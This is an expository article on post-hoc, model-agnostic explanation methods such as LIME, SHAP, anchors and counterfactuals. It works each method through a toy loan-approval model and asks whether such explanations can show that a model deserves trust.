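# Post-hoc, model-agnostic explanations and whether they can show that a model deserves trust

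## Explaining a trained model from the outside

Post-hoc, model-agnostic explanation methods describe how a machine-learning model behaves without looking inside it. An analyst feeds the model chosen inputs, records the outputs, and summarizes the pattern in a readable form, such as a short list of the inputs that mattered most. The two best-known methods are LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), and *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) still describes them as the most widely adopted. The researchers who introduced them hoped they would help people decide when to trust a model, but critics have disputed from the start that they can.

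### What a trained model is

A predictive model is a rule for turning a description of a case into a prediction. Each item in the description, such as income or postcode, is a feature. Developers usually make a model through supervised learning, in which they give a training algorithm many past cases with known outcomes. The algorithm then produces a model that predicts the outcomes of other cases. The model's output is often a number, which a separate decision rule turns into an action.

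A toy model of a bank's lending will serve as the example from here on. It has three features, each of them either 1 (yes) or 0 (no): high income (I), low debt (D) and an address in a favoured postcode (P). The score is

f = 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.3·P

and the bank approves every application that scores above 0.45. Everyone starts at 0.2. High income and low debt add 0.4, but only together, because the product I·D is zero unless both are 1. A favoured postcode adds 0.3 whatever the other two features are. Three yes/no features allow eight different inputs:

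| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Favoured postcode (P) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | declined |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | declined |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | declined |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | approved |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | approved |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | approved |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approved |

The running example is an applicant with a high income, low debt and no favoured postcode (I=1, D=1, P=0). The applicant's score is 0.6, and the bank approves the loan.

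Anyone can understand this whole model. It passes the strictest test of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), which is that a person with the input and the model's parameters could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Most models in practical use fail this test. A neural network passes its input through many layers of multiplication by learned weights, and according to Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview*, one prediction can take millions of multiplications, which no human could follow. A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees (branching series of questions), sometimes a thousand of them. Listing every input, as the table does, also quickly becomes impractical, because just thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion combinations.

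This matters because training only finds correlations between inputs and outcomes, which don't reliably amount to sensible rules. In a later version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton imagines an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It might learn to label everything orange a basketball, and it would still score well on pictures from the same collection that the developers held out for testing. A mistake like that is easy to spot in a three-term formula, but in a large network it could be anywhere among the weights.

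### Simple models, and explanations added afterwards

People can choose a black-box model's inputs and observe its outputs, but they cannot see or cannot follow how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, separates two reasons for this. A function may be too complicated for any human to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. The loan model is a black box to an applicant who gets only a letter from the bank, even though it is transparent to a reader who has the formula.

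One alternative to explaining a black box is to use an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow directly, such as a short rule list or a small decision tree. Whether a person can follow a model depends on its size as well as its type. Lipton argues that a linear model with very many features, or a long enough rule list, can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

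Researchers have long disagreed about whether simple models are less accurate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* that they often are. Their example was judging whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative opinion, where the vocabulary alone is too large for any short set of rules to do well. Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between simplicity and accuracy a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful, named quantities. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and Rudin reports that a list of three rules using only age and number of past crimes is equally accurate. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ribeiro and his colleagues draw on raw text and Rudin draws on tables. Lending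 looks much more like Rudin's cases, so a bank that chooses a black box for it ought to be able to say what it gains.

The other option is to keep the complicated model and explain its behaviour. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's behaviour, produced after training by a separate procedure that leaves the model unchanged. The bank could add or remove such a procedure without changing any score in the table.

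Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one prediction, for example that the applicant's high income and low debt together raised the score from 0.2 to 0.6. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all inputs, or in practice its average behaviour over a dataset. Both can be accurate and still point to different features. In this model, gaining a favoured postcode always adds 0.3 to the score. Gaining a high income adds 0.4 for people with low debt and nothing for anyone else, an average of 0.2 over the table. Low debt likewise adds 0.4 only for people with a high income, and also averages 0.2. Postcode therefore has the largest average effect, but it contributed nothing to this applicant's 0.6, while losing either the high income or the low debt would have made the application fail.

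### How much access a method needs

A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works on any kind of model. Molnar's chapter describes a common recipe of changing some data, collecting the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregating the results. LIME and SHAP both follow this recipe. LIME fits a simple formula to the model's predictions near one case, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory to divide a prediction among the features.

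Ribeiro and colleagues valued model-agnostic explanations for their flexibility. A company can keep the same style of explanation when it replaces its model, or use it to compare two models of quite different types. The explanation also need not use the model's own features. If a text classifier represents words as strings of numbers, for example, the explanation can still refer to the words themselves. They also conceded that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, a limit that matters for lending.

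Some other post-hoc methods need access to the model's internals. Gradient-based methods work backwards through a network's layers to compute gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input number changes slightly. In image recognition, the result is usually a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. These methods need access to the gradients and work only on differentiable models, those whose output varies smoothly enough for gradients to exist. Mechanistic interpretability needs more access because it studies how a network's components work together to produce its output. It requires the weights, which are the numbers set in training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes.

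Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort these requirements by what an outside examiner may do. With black-box access, an examiner can design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. With white-box access, the examiner can also see the weights, activations and gradients, and train the model further. Grey-box access covers arrangements in between. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares black-box access to being able to crash-test a car, and access to the weights to being able to inspect every component as well.

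The families differ mainly in the access they need to the model, and less in their results than one might expect. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites a finding by Agarwal and colleagues that SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME for continuous data give the same explanation on average if both draw their random variations from the same bell-shaped distribution. SmoothGrad is a gradient method that averages over many noisy copies of an input. Lipton points out that people mostly apply LIME to models that do have gradients, and it is unclear to him what they then get beyond a noisy estimate of the gradient. That is a fair complaint against a developer who has the whole model, but an outside examiner who can only submit queries may have nothing better than the noisy estimate.

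Not every explanation labelled "SHAP" is model-agnostic. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents Kernel SHAP, which works on any model using only queries, alongside faster versions that exploit the structure of particular models, such as neural networks.

### Where the methods came from, and the question of trust

Interpretable models are much older than the effort to explain opaque ones. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, trace them to the linear regressions of Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet at the start of the nineteenth century. Statisticians in that tradition kept models readable by restricting their form in advance, whereas machine-learning researchers generally let a model become as complex as predictive performance required.

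Attempts to make models more readable after training go back at least to 1996, when Craven and Shavlik extracted a decision tree from a trained neural network. In 2010, seven years before SHAP, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained individual classifications by changing the inputs and applying game theory. Counts of papers and web searches collected by Molnar and colleagues suggest that the field began to grow rapidly around 2015. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI, and the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which many read as giving people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the DARPA programme with moving post-hoc methods into the mainstream, and the regulation with making explainable AI a legal compliance issue, which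 shaped both company practice and academic research.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, starting from the observation that people will not use a model they do not trust. It distinguished two kinds of trust. Trusting a prediction means being willing to act on it, as a loan officer does who approves a loan based on the model's output of 0.6. Trusting a model means expecting it to behave reasonably in use, which the bank's managers have to decide before they install it. For the officer, the paper proposed explaining the single prediction. It said that one explanation is not enough for the managers, and proposed giving them a small set of explained predictions, chosen to cover the features that matter most across many cases.

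"Why Should I Trust You?" also argues that test scores alone cannot show that a model deserves trust. It cites a case in which the patient's ID number correlated strongly with the diagnosis in both the training data and the held-out data. A model could use that number to score very well, then fail on new patients. The problem would be hard to spot from the raw predictions, but easy to spot from a list of influential features with "patient ID" near the top.

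A year later, Lundberg and Lee opened the SHAP paper by stating that the ability to interpret a model's output correctly "engenders appropriate user trust". To address the tension they saw between accuracy and readability, they proposed explaining a complex model with a simpler approximation, while treating a simple model as its own best explanation. They then showed that six existing methods, including LIME, all use an approximation of the same form. They do not explain in the introduction what would make trust appropriate.

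Lipton had already objected to this kind of gap in 2016, at the same workshop where Ribeiro and colleagues argued for model-agnostic methods. Papers kept offering interpretability as a means to trust, he wrote, "But what is trust?" If it is confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model should be demonstrably trustworthy, and interpretability would serve no purpose. If it is a feeling of ease with a model one understands, explanations may well produce it, but the feeling might serve no purpose either. Trust could also mean being comfortable handing over control, which depends on which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many. An examiner can find that out without an explanation, by comparing the model's errors with those of people.

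Lipton did allow that trust might mean confidence that a model will do well in real use, where conditions or goals may differ from those of training. His example is a model that forecasts crime so that a police force can allocate its officers. One might trust its predictions to be accurate but not trust it to account for racial bias in the data, or for the effect of its own forecasts on which neighbourhoods get over-policed. The patient ID is another example, since it predicts the diagnosis only in the hospital's files. Explanations seem to have the most to contribute to this kind of trust, but the standard is demanding because they have to reveal something about the model that its test results do not.

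In the later version of the essay, Lipton added a warning that developers who tune explanations until people find them satisfying may end up, deliberately or not, with explanations that are plausible but misleading. A decade on, the doubts have spread. Afroogh and colleagues collect verdicts on explainable AI that range from "in trouble" to "dead", though LIME and SHAP remain in wide use.

The loan model shows why it is hard to tell from a single explanation whether a model deserves trust. An officer reads that high income and low debt raised the applicant's score above the approval threshold. This is true, and it is what a careful lender would hope to read. But the same model approves people with neither a high income nor low debt because of where they live. This raises the question of whether an explanation can show that a model deserves trust or can only make people trust it.

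## How the main methods produce an explanation

People need to know which question an explanation answers before they can judge whether it is a reason to trust a model. For the approved applicant in the loan example, LIME produces a set of slopes, SHAP divides her score among the features, an anchor search produces a rule, and a counterfactual search produces a changed application. The postcode gets +0.3 from LIME and −0.15 from SHAP, while the anchor doesn't include it and the closest counterfactuals don't change it. None of these results is a mistake, because each method answers a different question.

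In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) list seven questions that an email user might have about her spam filter. They argue that a full answer to why the filter marked an email as spam would have to cover the training data and the developers' choices, neither of which explanation algorithms use. These algorithms can only address how to represent the model as a simple function of attributes that people understand. The methods below can therefore describe how the bank's score depends on postcode, but they can't show the applicant why the model learned this dependence.

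### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple formula as a surrogate model, meaning one that imitates the outputs of a more complicated model. The surrogate only has to be accurate near the case being explained.

LIME first translates the case into yes/no components that a person can recognise. For a text these are the words, each present or absent, and for a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. For columns of numbers, the standard software cuts each column into four ranges at the quartiles of a dataset, and records whether a value falls in the same range as the case under study (Garreau and von Luxburg, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, 2020). An explanation of a loan decision would therefore mention something like "income between £40,000 and £60,000" instead of income as such. The user has to supply the dataset, as *Explaining the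 Explainer* (2020) points out, and rarely has the one used to train the model.

LIME then samples by making many altered copies of the case. It deletes random words, greys out random patches, or, for each column, picks a range at random and draws a value from it. It sends every copy to the model and records the output. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction with 5,000 copies took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, and around ten minutes for an image-recognition network.

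The copies do not all count equally. Each gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the case, z is a copy, D is a distance measure, and σ is the bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. With a large σ, distant copies count almost as much as near ones.

LIME then chooses the surrogate g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

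The sum runs over all the copies, and z′ is the yes/no description of copy z. The first term is the surrogate's weighted squared error, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Usually g is a weighted sum of components, and the penalty is then zero for up to K components and infinite beyond that, so the user never sees more than K. Finding the best K components would take too long, so LIME selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of the selected components by least squares.

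The loan model is small enough to skip the sampling and use all eight inputs. If they all count equally, the best linear surrogate is

g = 0.1 + 0.2·I + 0.2·D + 0.3·P

It misses the true score by exactly 0.1 on every input, and gives the applicant 0.5 instead of 0.6. Postcode has the largest coefficient, so a user who asked for one feature (K = 1) would see only the postcode.

Now suppose that only the applicant and her three closest neighbours count, meaning the people who differ from her in a single feature. Their scores are 0.6 for her, 0.2 without the high income, 0.2 without the low debt and 0.9 with a favoured postcode. A linear surrogate can match all four:

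g = −0.2 + 0.4·I + 0.4·D + 0.3·P

Income and debt now outrank postcode. The model is the same and so is the applicant, but the ranking has flipped because the neighbourhood is smaller. (The LIME software codes each feature as "same as this applicant", so its output would show "no favoured postcode" with −0.3. The meaning doesn't change.)

We can calculate where the flip happens by giving the applicant a weight of 1 and each one-change neighbour a weight of a. If the squared distance is the number of changed features, the exponential formula gives a² to anyone with two changes and a³ to the person with three. Income only matters for people with low debt, who make up a share 1/(1 + a) of the total weight, so the income coefficient is 0.4/(1 + a). This coefficient is 0.2 when a is 1, rises towards 0.4 as a approaches zero, and equals the postcode's 0.3 when a is one third. Anyone who chooses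 a larger a than one third will report that postcode matters most.

Few users would know which side of this line they are on. *Explaining the Explainer* gives the default bandwidth as 0.75 times the number of features, in a formula that divides by 2σ² instead of σ². For three features, *a* is then about 0.91 and the income coefficient about 0.21, so the default falls well on the postcode's side. Garreau and von Luxburg call the bandwidth the method's main free parameter, and prove that for some models a particular bandwidth can cancel a coefficient. More reassuringly, they also prove that with enough samples, LIME gives a weight of zero to features the model ignores, and that if the model is linear, the explanation is proportional to the model's coefficients.

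LIME therefore finds the short weighted sum that best imitates the model in a neighbourhood of a given size. In the smaller neighbourhood, the coefficient for income is 0.4, which is how much this applicant's score would drop if her income fell. In the larger one it is 0.2, which averages her drop with that of people for whom income makes no difference. The smaller neighbourhood looks better for a lender who wants to know about this applicant, but its weighted sum is badly wrong further out. It gives −0.2 to a person with none of the three features, whose actual score is 0.2.

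Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be so nonlinear near a case that no linear surrogate is faithful. They suggested measuring the surrogate's error on the sampled copies and showing it to the user, which would reveal the 0.1 error in the equal-weight fit. Reporting the error would not help when the components are unsuitable. In their example, a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", but patches that are either present or greyed out cannot represent a tint that covers the whole picture.

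### SHAP

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides credit using a rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. In 1953 Shapley asked how players should split a payoff they earned together when each player's contribution depends on who else takes part. In SHAP, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's score.

This requires a score for every subset of the features, and most models cannot run with some of their inputs missing. SHAP gets around the problem with stand-in values. It keeps the applicant's own values for the features in a subset S, fills in the others from a background distribution, and averages the resulting scores. The average is v(S). If the background makes each feature 1 half the time, independently of the others, the loan model gives these values:

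| Features kept at the applicant's values | Average score v(S) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.45 |
| income | 0.55 |
| debt | 0.55 |
| postcode | 0.30 |
| income and debt | 0.75 |
| income and postcode | 0.40 |
| debt and postcode | 0.40 |
| all three | 0.60 |

The Shapley value of feature i, with n features in total, is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in the average score when feature i joins the subset. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a helpful reading of the first bracket. If the features arrive one at a time in random order, it is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i. The Shapley value is thus the feature's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

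With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each subset of one and 1/3 for the subset of two. For income, taking the subsets in the order none, debt, postcode, and debt with postcode:

φ(income) = 1/3·(0.55 − 0.45) + 1/6·(0.75 − 0.55) + 1/6·(0.40 − 0.30) + 1/3·(0.60 − 0.40) = 0.15

Debt has the same role in the formula and also gets 0.15. All four differences for postcode are −0.15, so its value is −0.15. The three values sum to 0.15, the gap between the applicant's score of 0.6 and the background average of 0.45.

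SHAP gives her postcode −0.15 because it compares her with the background, where half the people have a favoured postcode and the average person gains 0.15 from it. The postcode term in the formula is zero for her, so an officer who reads "postcode: −0.15" as a penalty for living in a bad area would be wrong.

Shapley's rule is not the only conceivable way to split the 0.15, but it is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

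- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the whole difference between the score and the background average.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every subset get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the average gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if a payoff is the sum of two others, so are its Shapley values.

The loan model shows why the axioms allow only one answer. Additivity allows the terms 0.4·I·D and 0.3·P to be treated separately. The first term equals 0.4 for the applicant and 0.1 on average, which leaves 0.3 to divide. Postcode does not appear in that term, so under the dummy axiom it gets none of the 0.3. Symmetry then requires an even split between I and D, 0.15 each. The second term equals 0 for her and 0.15 on average, and postcode gets the whole −0.15 because it is the only input in that term. Shapley's general proof similarly breaks any payoff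 into simple pieces and uses the axioms to settle each one.

Lundberg and Lee adapted this result to explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up. Their versions of the requirements are local accuracy (the explanation reproduces the model's score for the case), missingness (an absent feature gets zero) and consistency. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's value must not fall. They proved that, for a fixed v, only Shapley values meet all three. LIME's weights come from rules of thumb and don't have this guarantee. The equal-weight surrogate above breaks local accuracy by giving the applicant 0.5.

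The cost of exactness is that n features have 2ⁿ subsets. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's model-agnostic version, avoids the full count by turning the problem into a weighted regression like LIME's. It samples subsets, obtains v(S) for each by querying the model, and fits a weighted sum of the features present. The weight of a subset is

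(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives an infinite weight to the empty and the full subset, so the fit has to reproduce 0.45 and 0.6 exactly. The six subsets in between each weigh 1/3 in the loan example, and the regression again gives 0.15, 0.15 and −0.15. With more features, the heaviest of the remaining weights go to subsets that contain almost nothing or almost everything. This is quite unlike LIME's preference for copies close to the case.

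#### The choice of background

The axioms determine a unique way to divide a payoff once v is given, but they don't determine what v should be. Suppose the bank compares the applicant with one fixed reference person instead of an average. If that person has none of the three features and scores 0.2, income and debt get 0.2 each and postcode gets 0. If the reference person has a high income but high debt, the score is again 0.2, but debt gets the full 0.4 and income gets nothing, because the two people do not differ in income. Sarpong and Commey work through the same effect for the product of two inputs and conclude that each answer is valid for its own comparison.

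When features are correlated, the values also depend on how the missing features are filled in. Suppose 80% of people with a high income live in a favoured postcode, against 20% of everyone else, and debt is independent of both. The marginal approach fills in the missing features without using this link, so the values stay at 0.15 for income, 0.15 for debt and −0.15 for postcode. The conditional approach fills them in with values typical of people who share the known ones, so learning that someone has a high income also raises the expected postcode bonus. The values become 0.245 for income, 0.14 for debt and −0.235 for postcode, although income and debt have identical roles in the model.

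Researchers disagree about which approach is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum favour the marginal approach because the conditional one confuses association with causation, so a feature can get credit for what it reveals about another. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional approach for risk management because the marginal one queries the model about combinations that never occur in the data. The marginal approach seems better for checking how the bank's model uses postcodes, because it reflects the model and not the local housing market, but the unrealistic combinations are still a drawback.

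Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional average but assumed that features were independent to compute it, and Kernel SHAP still uses the marginal approach by default. More options have since appeared. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight versions in use or feasible in production, including fixed baselines, several ways of sampling from the data, and backgrounds restricted to cases with a particular model output. Because SHAP values compare a prediction with a background, a report that gives the values without naming the background is incomplete.

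### Anchors

In this example, LIME and SHAP explain the applicant's score. A user could also apply them to the decision, coded as 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and would get different numbers. With the independent 50/50 background, SHAP would give about 0.29 each to income and debt and −0.21 to postcode. Anchors always explain the decision. An anchor is a rule, made of facts about the case, that almost guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are.

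Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) introduced the method in *Anchors* partly to address a weakness in LIME, their earlier method. LIME's coefficients don't show how far from the explained case they still hold. In one of their examples, a LIME explanation shows that the word "not" raises the predicted positivity of a sentence, as in "not bad". A reader might expect "not" to do the same in other sentences, where it has the opposite effect. A rule such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'" shows where it applies.

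Two quantities describe a rule A:

- **Precision** is the share of cases satisfying A that get the same decision as the original.
- **Coverage** is the share of all cases that satisfy A.

Both depend on a perturbation distribution, which supplies the altered cases that the method tests. For tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the features named in the rule and take the rest from rows of a validation dataset. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is at least τ, a threshold they set to 0.95.

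For the loan example, let all eight inputs be equally likely. The search starts from an empty rule, which covers everybody and has a precision of 5/8, since the bank approves five of the eight. It then tries each fact about the applicant as a first condition:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| high income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| low debt | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| no favoured postcode | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high income and low debt | 1 | 1/4 |
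| high income and no favoured postcode | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The rule "high income" falls short of the precision threshold because the bank declines people with a high income, high debt and no favoured postcode. Adding "low debt" raises the precision to 1, and the search stops with the anchor "high income and low debt". With a threshold of 0.7, the search would have stopped at "high income", and the officer would have read that a high income is enough for approval.

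Each new condition can only reduce a rule's coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) describes precision as gradually rising over the same steps. This is what usually happens during the search, but a new condition can also lower precision. For example, adding "no favoured postcode" to "high income" lowers it from 3/4 to 1/2. The search avoids this by choosing the most precise candidate at each step.

Precision can't be computed exactly on a real model, so the algorithm estimates it by sampling. It treats the candidate rules like slot machines with unknown payout rates and directs its queries to those that could still be the best. It accepts a rule when the sampling makes it sufficiently likely that the rule's precision exceeds τ, with a permitted error rate of 5% in the original experiments. Ribeiro and colleagues kept ten candidate rules at a time so that the search could recover from a bad choice, and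 returned the acceptable rule with the highest coverage. *A Sea of Words* (2022), an analysis of anchors for text, describes how the default software instead looks for the shortest acceptable rule, because coverage can take a lot of computation and shorter rules tend to cover more.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tried anchors on real lending data, with a model made of 400 decision trees. A credit score of 649 or below was enough to anchor a bad-loan prediction. For one borrower, the anchor for a good loan combined a credit score between 649 and 699 with a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Anchors for the lending model each applied to 28% of unseen loans on average. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, the average was only about 1%.

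Cases near a decision boundary are the hardest to explain with an anchor. For one person in an income dataset, whose predicted probability of earning over $50,000 was 0.57, the anchor needed nine conditions, including age, race, sex and occupation. Such a rule is precise but applies to almost nobody else. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for data science and AI, adds that the method has to divide numerical features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds. The 649 threshold in the lending rule may therefore partly reflect how the analyst divided the credit scores.

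An anchor shows the officer a set of the applicant's features that suffices for approval. It doesn't list every route to approval. A favoured postcode would also suffice, but this applicant's anchor cannot include it because she doesn't have one. For a person with all three features, "favoured postcode" and "high income and low debt" are both perfect anchors. The search maximises coverage, so it would return the postcode, which covers half of all inputs instead of a quarter.

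### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input for which the model decides differently. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving people such explanations of automated decisions. Their example tells a refused applicant that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible, and they find it by solving

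min over x′, max over λ:  λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, x′ is the changed one, y′ is the score x′ should reach, and d is the distance between x and x′. The first term penalises any x′ whose score misses the target, and the second penalises large changes. In practice, the search starts with some λ, finds the best x′, and increases λ until the score is close enough to the target. Repeating the search from several random starting points can produce a varied set of counterfactuals.

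Wachter and colleagues ran this search with ADAM, an optimiser that follows gradients and is normally used to train neural networks, so despite the paper's title, their version needs more than queries. A strictly model-agnostic version has to search by trying out inputs, which is easy for the loan model. Removing either the applicant's high income or her low debt lowers her score from 0.6 to 0.2, and the bank declines. Giving her a favoured postcode raises the score to 0.9, and the approval stands. She therefore has two equally close counterfactuals, "if your income had not been high" and "if your debt had not been low".

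People who get a refusal are more likely to want a counterfactual explanation. For someone with none of the three features, the closest approved input differs only in postcode and scores 0.5. Changing income and debt instead would also lead to approval, but that takes two changes. If the distance function d counts a change of postcode as more than twice as large as either of the others, the explanation switches to income and debt. The choice of d is therefore partly a judgement about which changes are reasonable, and someone at the bank has to make it.

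Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring distance as

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature typically varies in the data. A change counts for less if people differ a lot in that feature anyway. Adding up absolute differences, instead of squaring them, also favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone. The formula doesn't work for every yes/no feature, however. If more than half the people share the same value, the median absolute deviation is zero and the distance involves a division by zero.

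"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" shows how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For each of five students, the method searched for the smallest changes that would give an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With plain squared distance, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, far off the scale, and an exam score of 20.6. Adjusting for how widely each feature varies changed these values to 2.9 and 34.1. The paper's recommended distance left the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. For both Black students among the five, the search also changed race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race.

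No such change appeared for the white students, though the same network produced their predictions. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that the model ignores it. Neither of the loan applicant's closest counterfactuals involves the postcode, but the model may still use it.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes strong counterfactuals, which are the closest inputs with a different decision, from weak ones, which have a different decision but may not be the closest. The search algorithms used in practice follow rules of thumb and do not guarantee strong counterfactuals. A weak counterfactual for the applicant might remove both her high income and her low debt. The bank would then decline her, but she could easily conclude that both changes are needed, even if one would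 be enough.

### Summaries of the whole model

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals each start from a single case. A manager deciding whether to install the model may prefer a global summary, and three kinds are common.

Partial dependence shows how a model's average score changes with one feature. An analyst sets that feature to the same value for everyone in a dataset, leaves the other features unchanged, and averages the model's scores. The analyst then repeats this for other values. If the eight loan inputs are equally common, setting everyone's income to low gives an average of 0.35, and setting it to high gives 0.55. For postcode, the average goes from 0.30 to 0.60. The 0.55 also appeared in the SHAP table, because v(income) is the same calculation.

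The rise of 0.2 for income applies to no one, because income affects the prediction only for people with low debt. Drawing a separate line for each person would show the two groups.

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on a feature. The analyst takes data with known outcomes, shuffles one column so that people receive each other's values, and records how much worse the model performs. Suppose all eight kinds of applicant are equally common in a large dataset and the bank's decisions are all correct. Shuffling either income or debt then makes 12.5% of the decisions wrong on average, and shuffling postcode makes 37.5% wrong. If the analyst instead measures the squared error of the score, taking the original scores as correct, the figures are 0.04 for income, 0.04 for debt and 0.045 for postcode. Postcode is therefore three times as important as income by the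 first measure but only slightly more important by the second.

Because permutation importance measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy, it can also miss a feature that the model uses heavily. If the people who repay are exactly those with both a high income and low debt, wherever they live, the bank is right about five of the eight kinds of applicant. It wrongly approves the other three because of their postcode alone. Shuffling the postcodes gives the bonus to different people, who are just as likely to repay, so the accuracy stays at five in eight on average. The importance of postcode is therefore zero, even though postcode has the largest average effect on the score and causes all the mistakes.

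A global surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complicated one over the whole dataset. The analyst trains it on the complicated model's outputs instead of the real outcomes. Renftle and colleagues define its fidelity as how well it predicts the original model, and note that simpler surrogates generally have lower fidelity. The best linear surrogate for the loan model is the equal-weight formula from the LIME example. It accounts for about 81% of the variation in the scores and reproduces seven of the eight decisions. The exception is the person with a favoured postcode but neither a high income nor low debt. The surrogate gives this person 0.4 and would decline them, but the bank's model gives them 0.5 and the bank approves them.

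A rule is a better surrogate here than the linear formula. The rule "approve anyone with a favoured postcode, and otherwise only people with both a high income and low debt" reproduces all eight decisions and is at least as easy to read. It doesn't give the scores, but a manager would learn more about the bank's policy from it. The best form of surrogate depends on the model, and an analyst can only find it by trying several and checking their fidelity.

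The table sets out what each method answers and what the person running it has to decide.

| Method | Question it answers | Choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which short weighted sum best imitates the model near this case? | Components or ranges; data for sampling; distance and bandwidth; number of features shown |
| SHAP | How does the gap between this score and the background average divide among the features? | Background distribution; marginal or conditional averages; number of subsets sampled |
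| Anchors | Which facts about this case are almost enough to produce the same decision? | Precision threshold; perturbation distribution; ranges for numerical features; search settings |
| Counterfactuals | What is the smallest change that would alter the decision? | Distance function; features that may change; target score; number of answers |
| Partial dependence | How does the average score change as one feature changes? | Dataset; feature and values to try |
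| Permutation importance | How much accuracy does the model lose without the information in one feature? | Dataset with known outcomes; measure of error; number of shuffles |
| Global surrogate | Which simple model best imitates this one overall? | Type and size of surrogate; dataset; measure of fidelity |

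## Trust, trustworthiness and the argument that explanations change only trust

None of these methods changes the model, but the results may make the officer more confident in it and lead her to follow its decisions more often, whether or not she is right to. Papers on explainable AI tend to call all of this "trust", which makes it hard to tell what an explanation has achieved.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

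Engineers who study automation had to separate trust from trustworthiness early, because people kept misjudging machines. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) describes how pilots failed to take over from an autopilot as it crashed their Airbus A320, and how a cruise ship with a faulty navigation system drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew didn't intervene. Operators at some paper mills made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

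Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not fully determine. For example, an operator may trust a machine but not have time to switch it on, and a loan officer may follow a model she distrusts because the bank tells her to.

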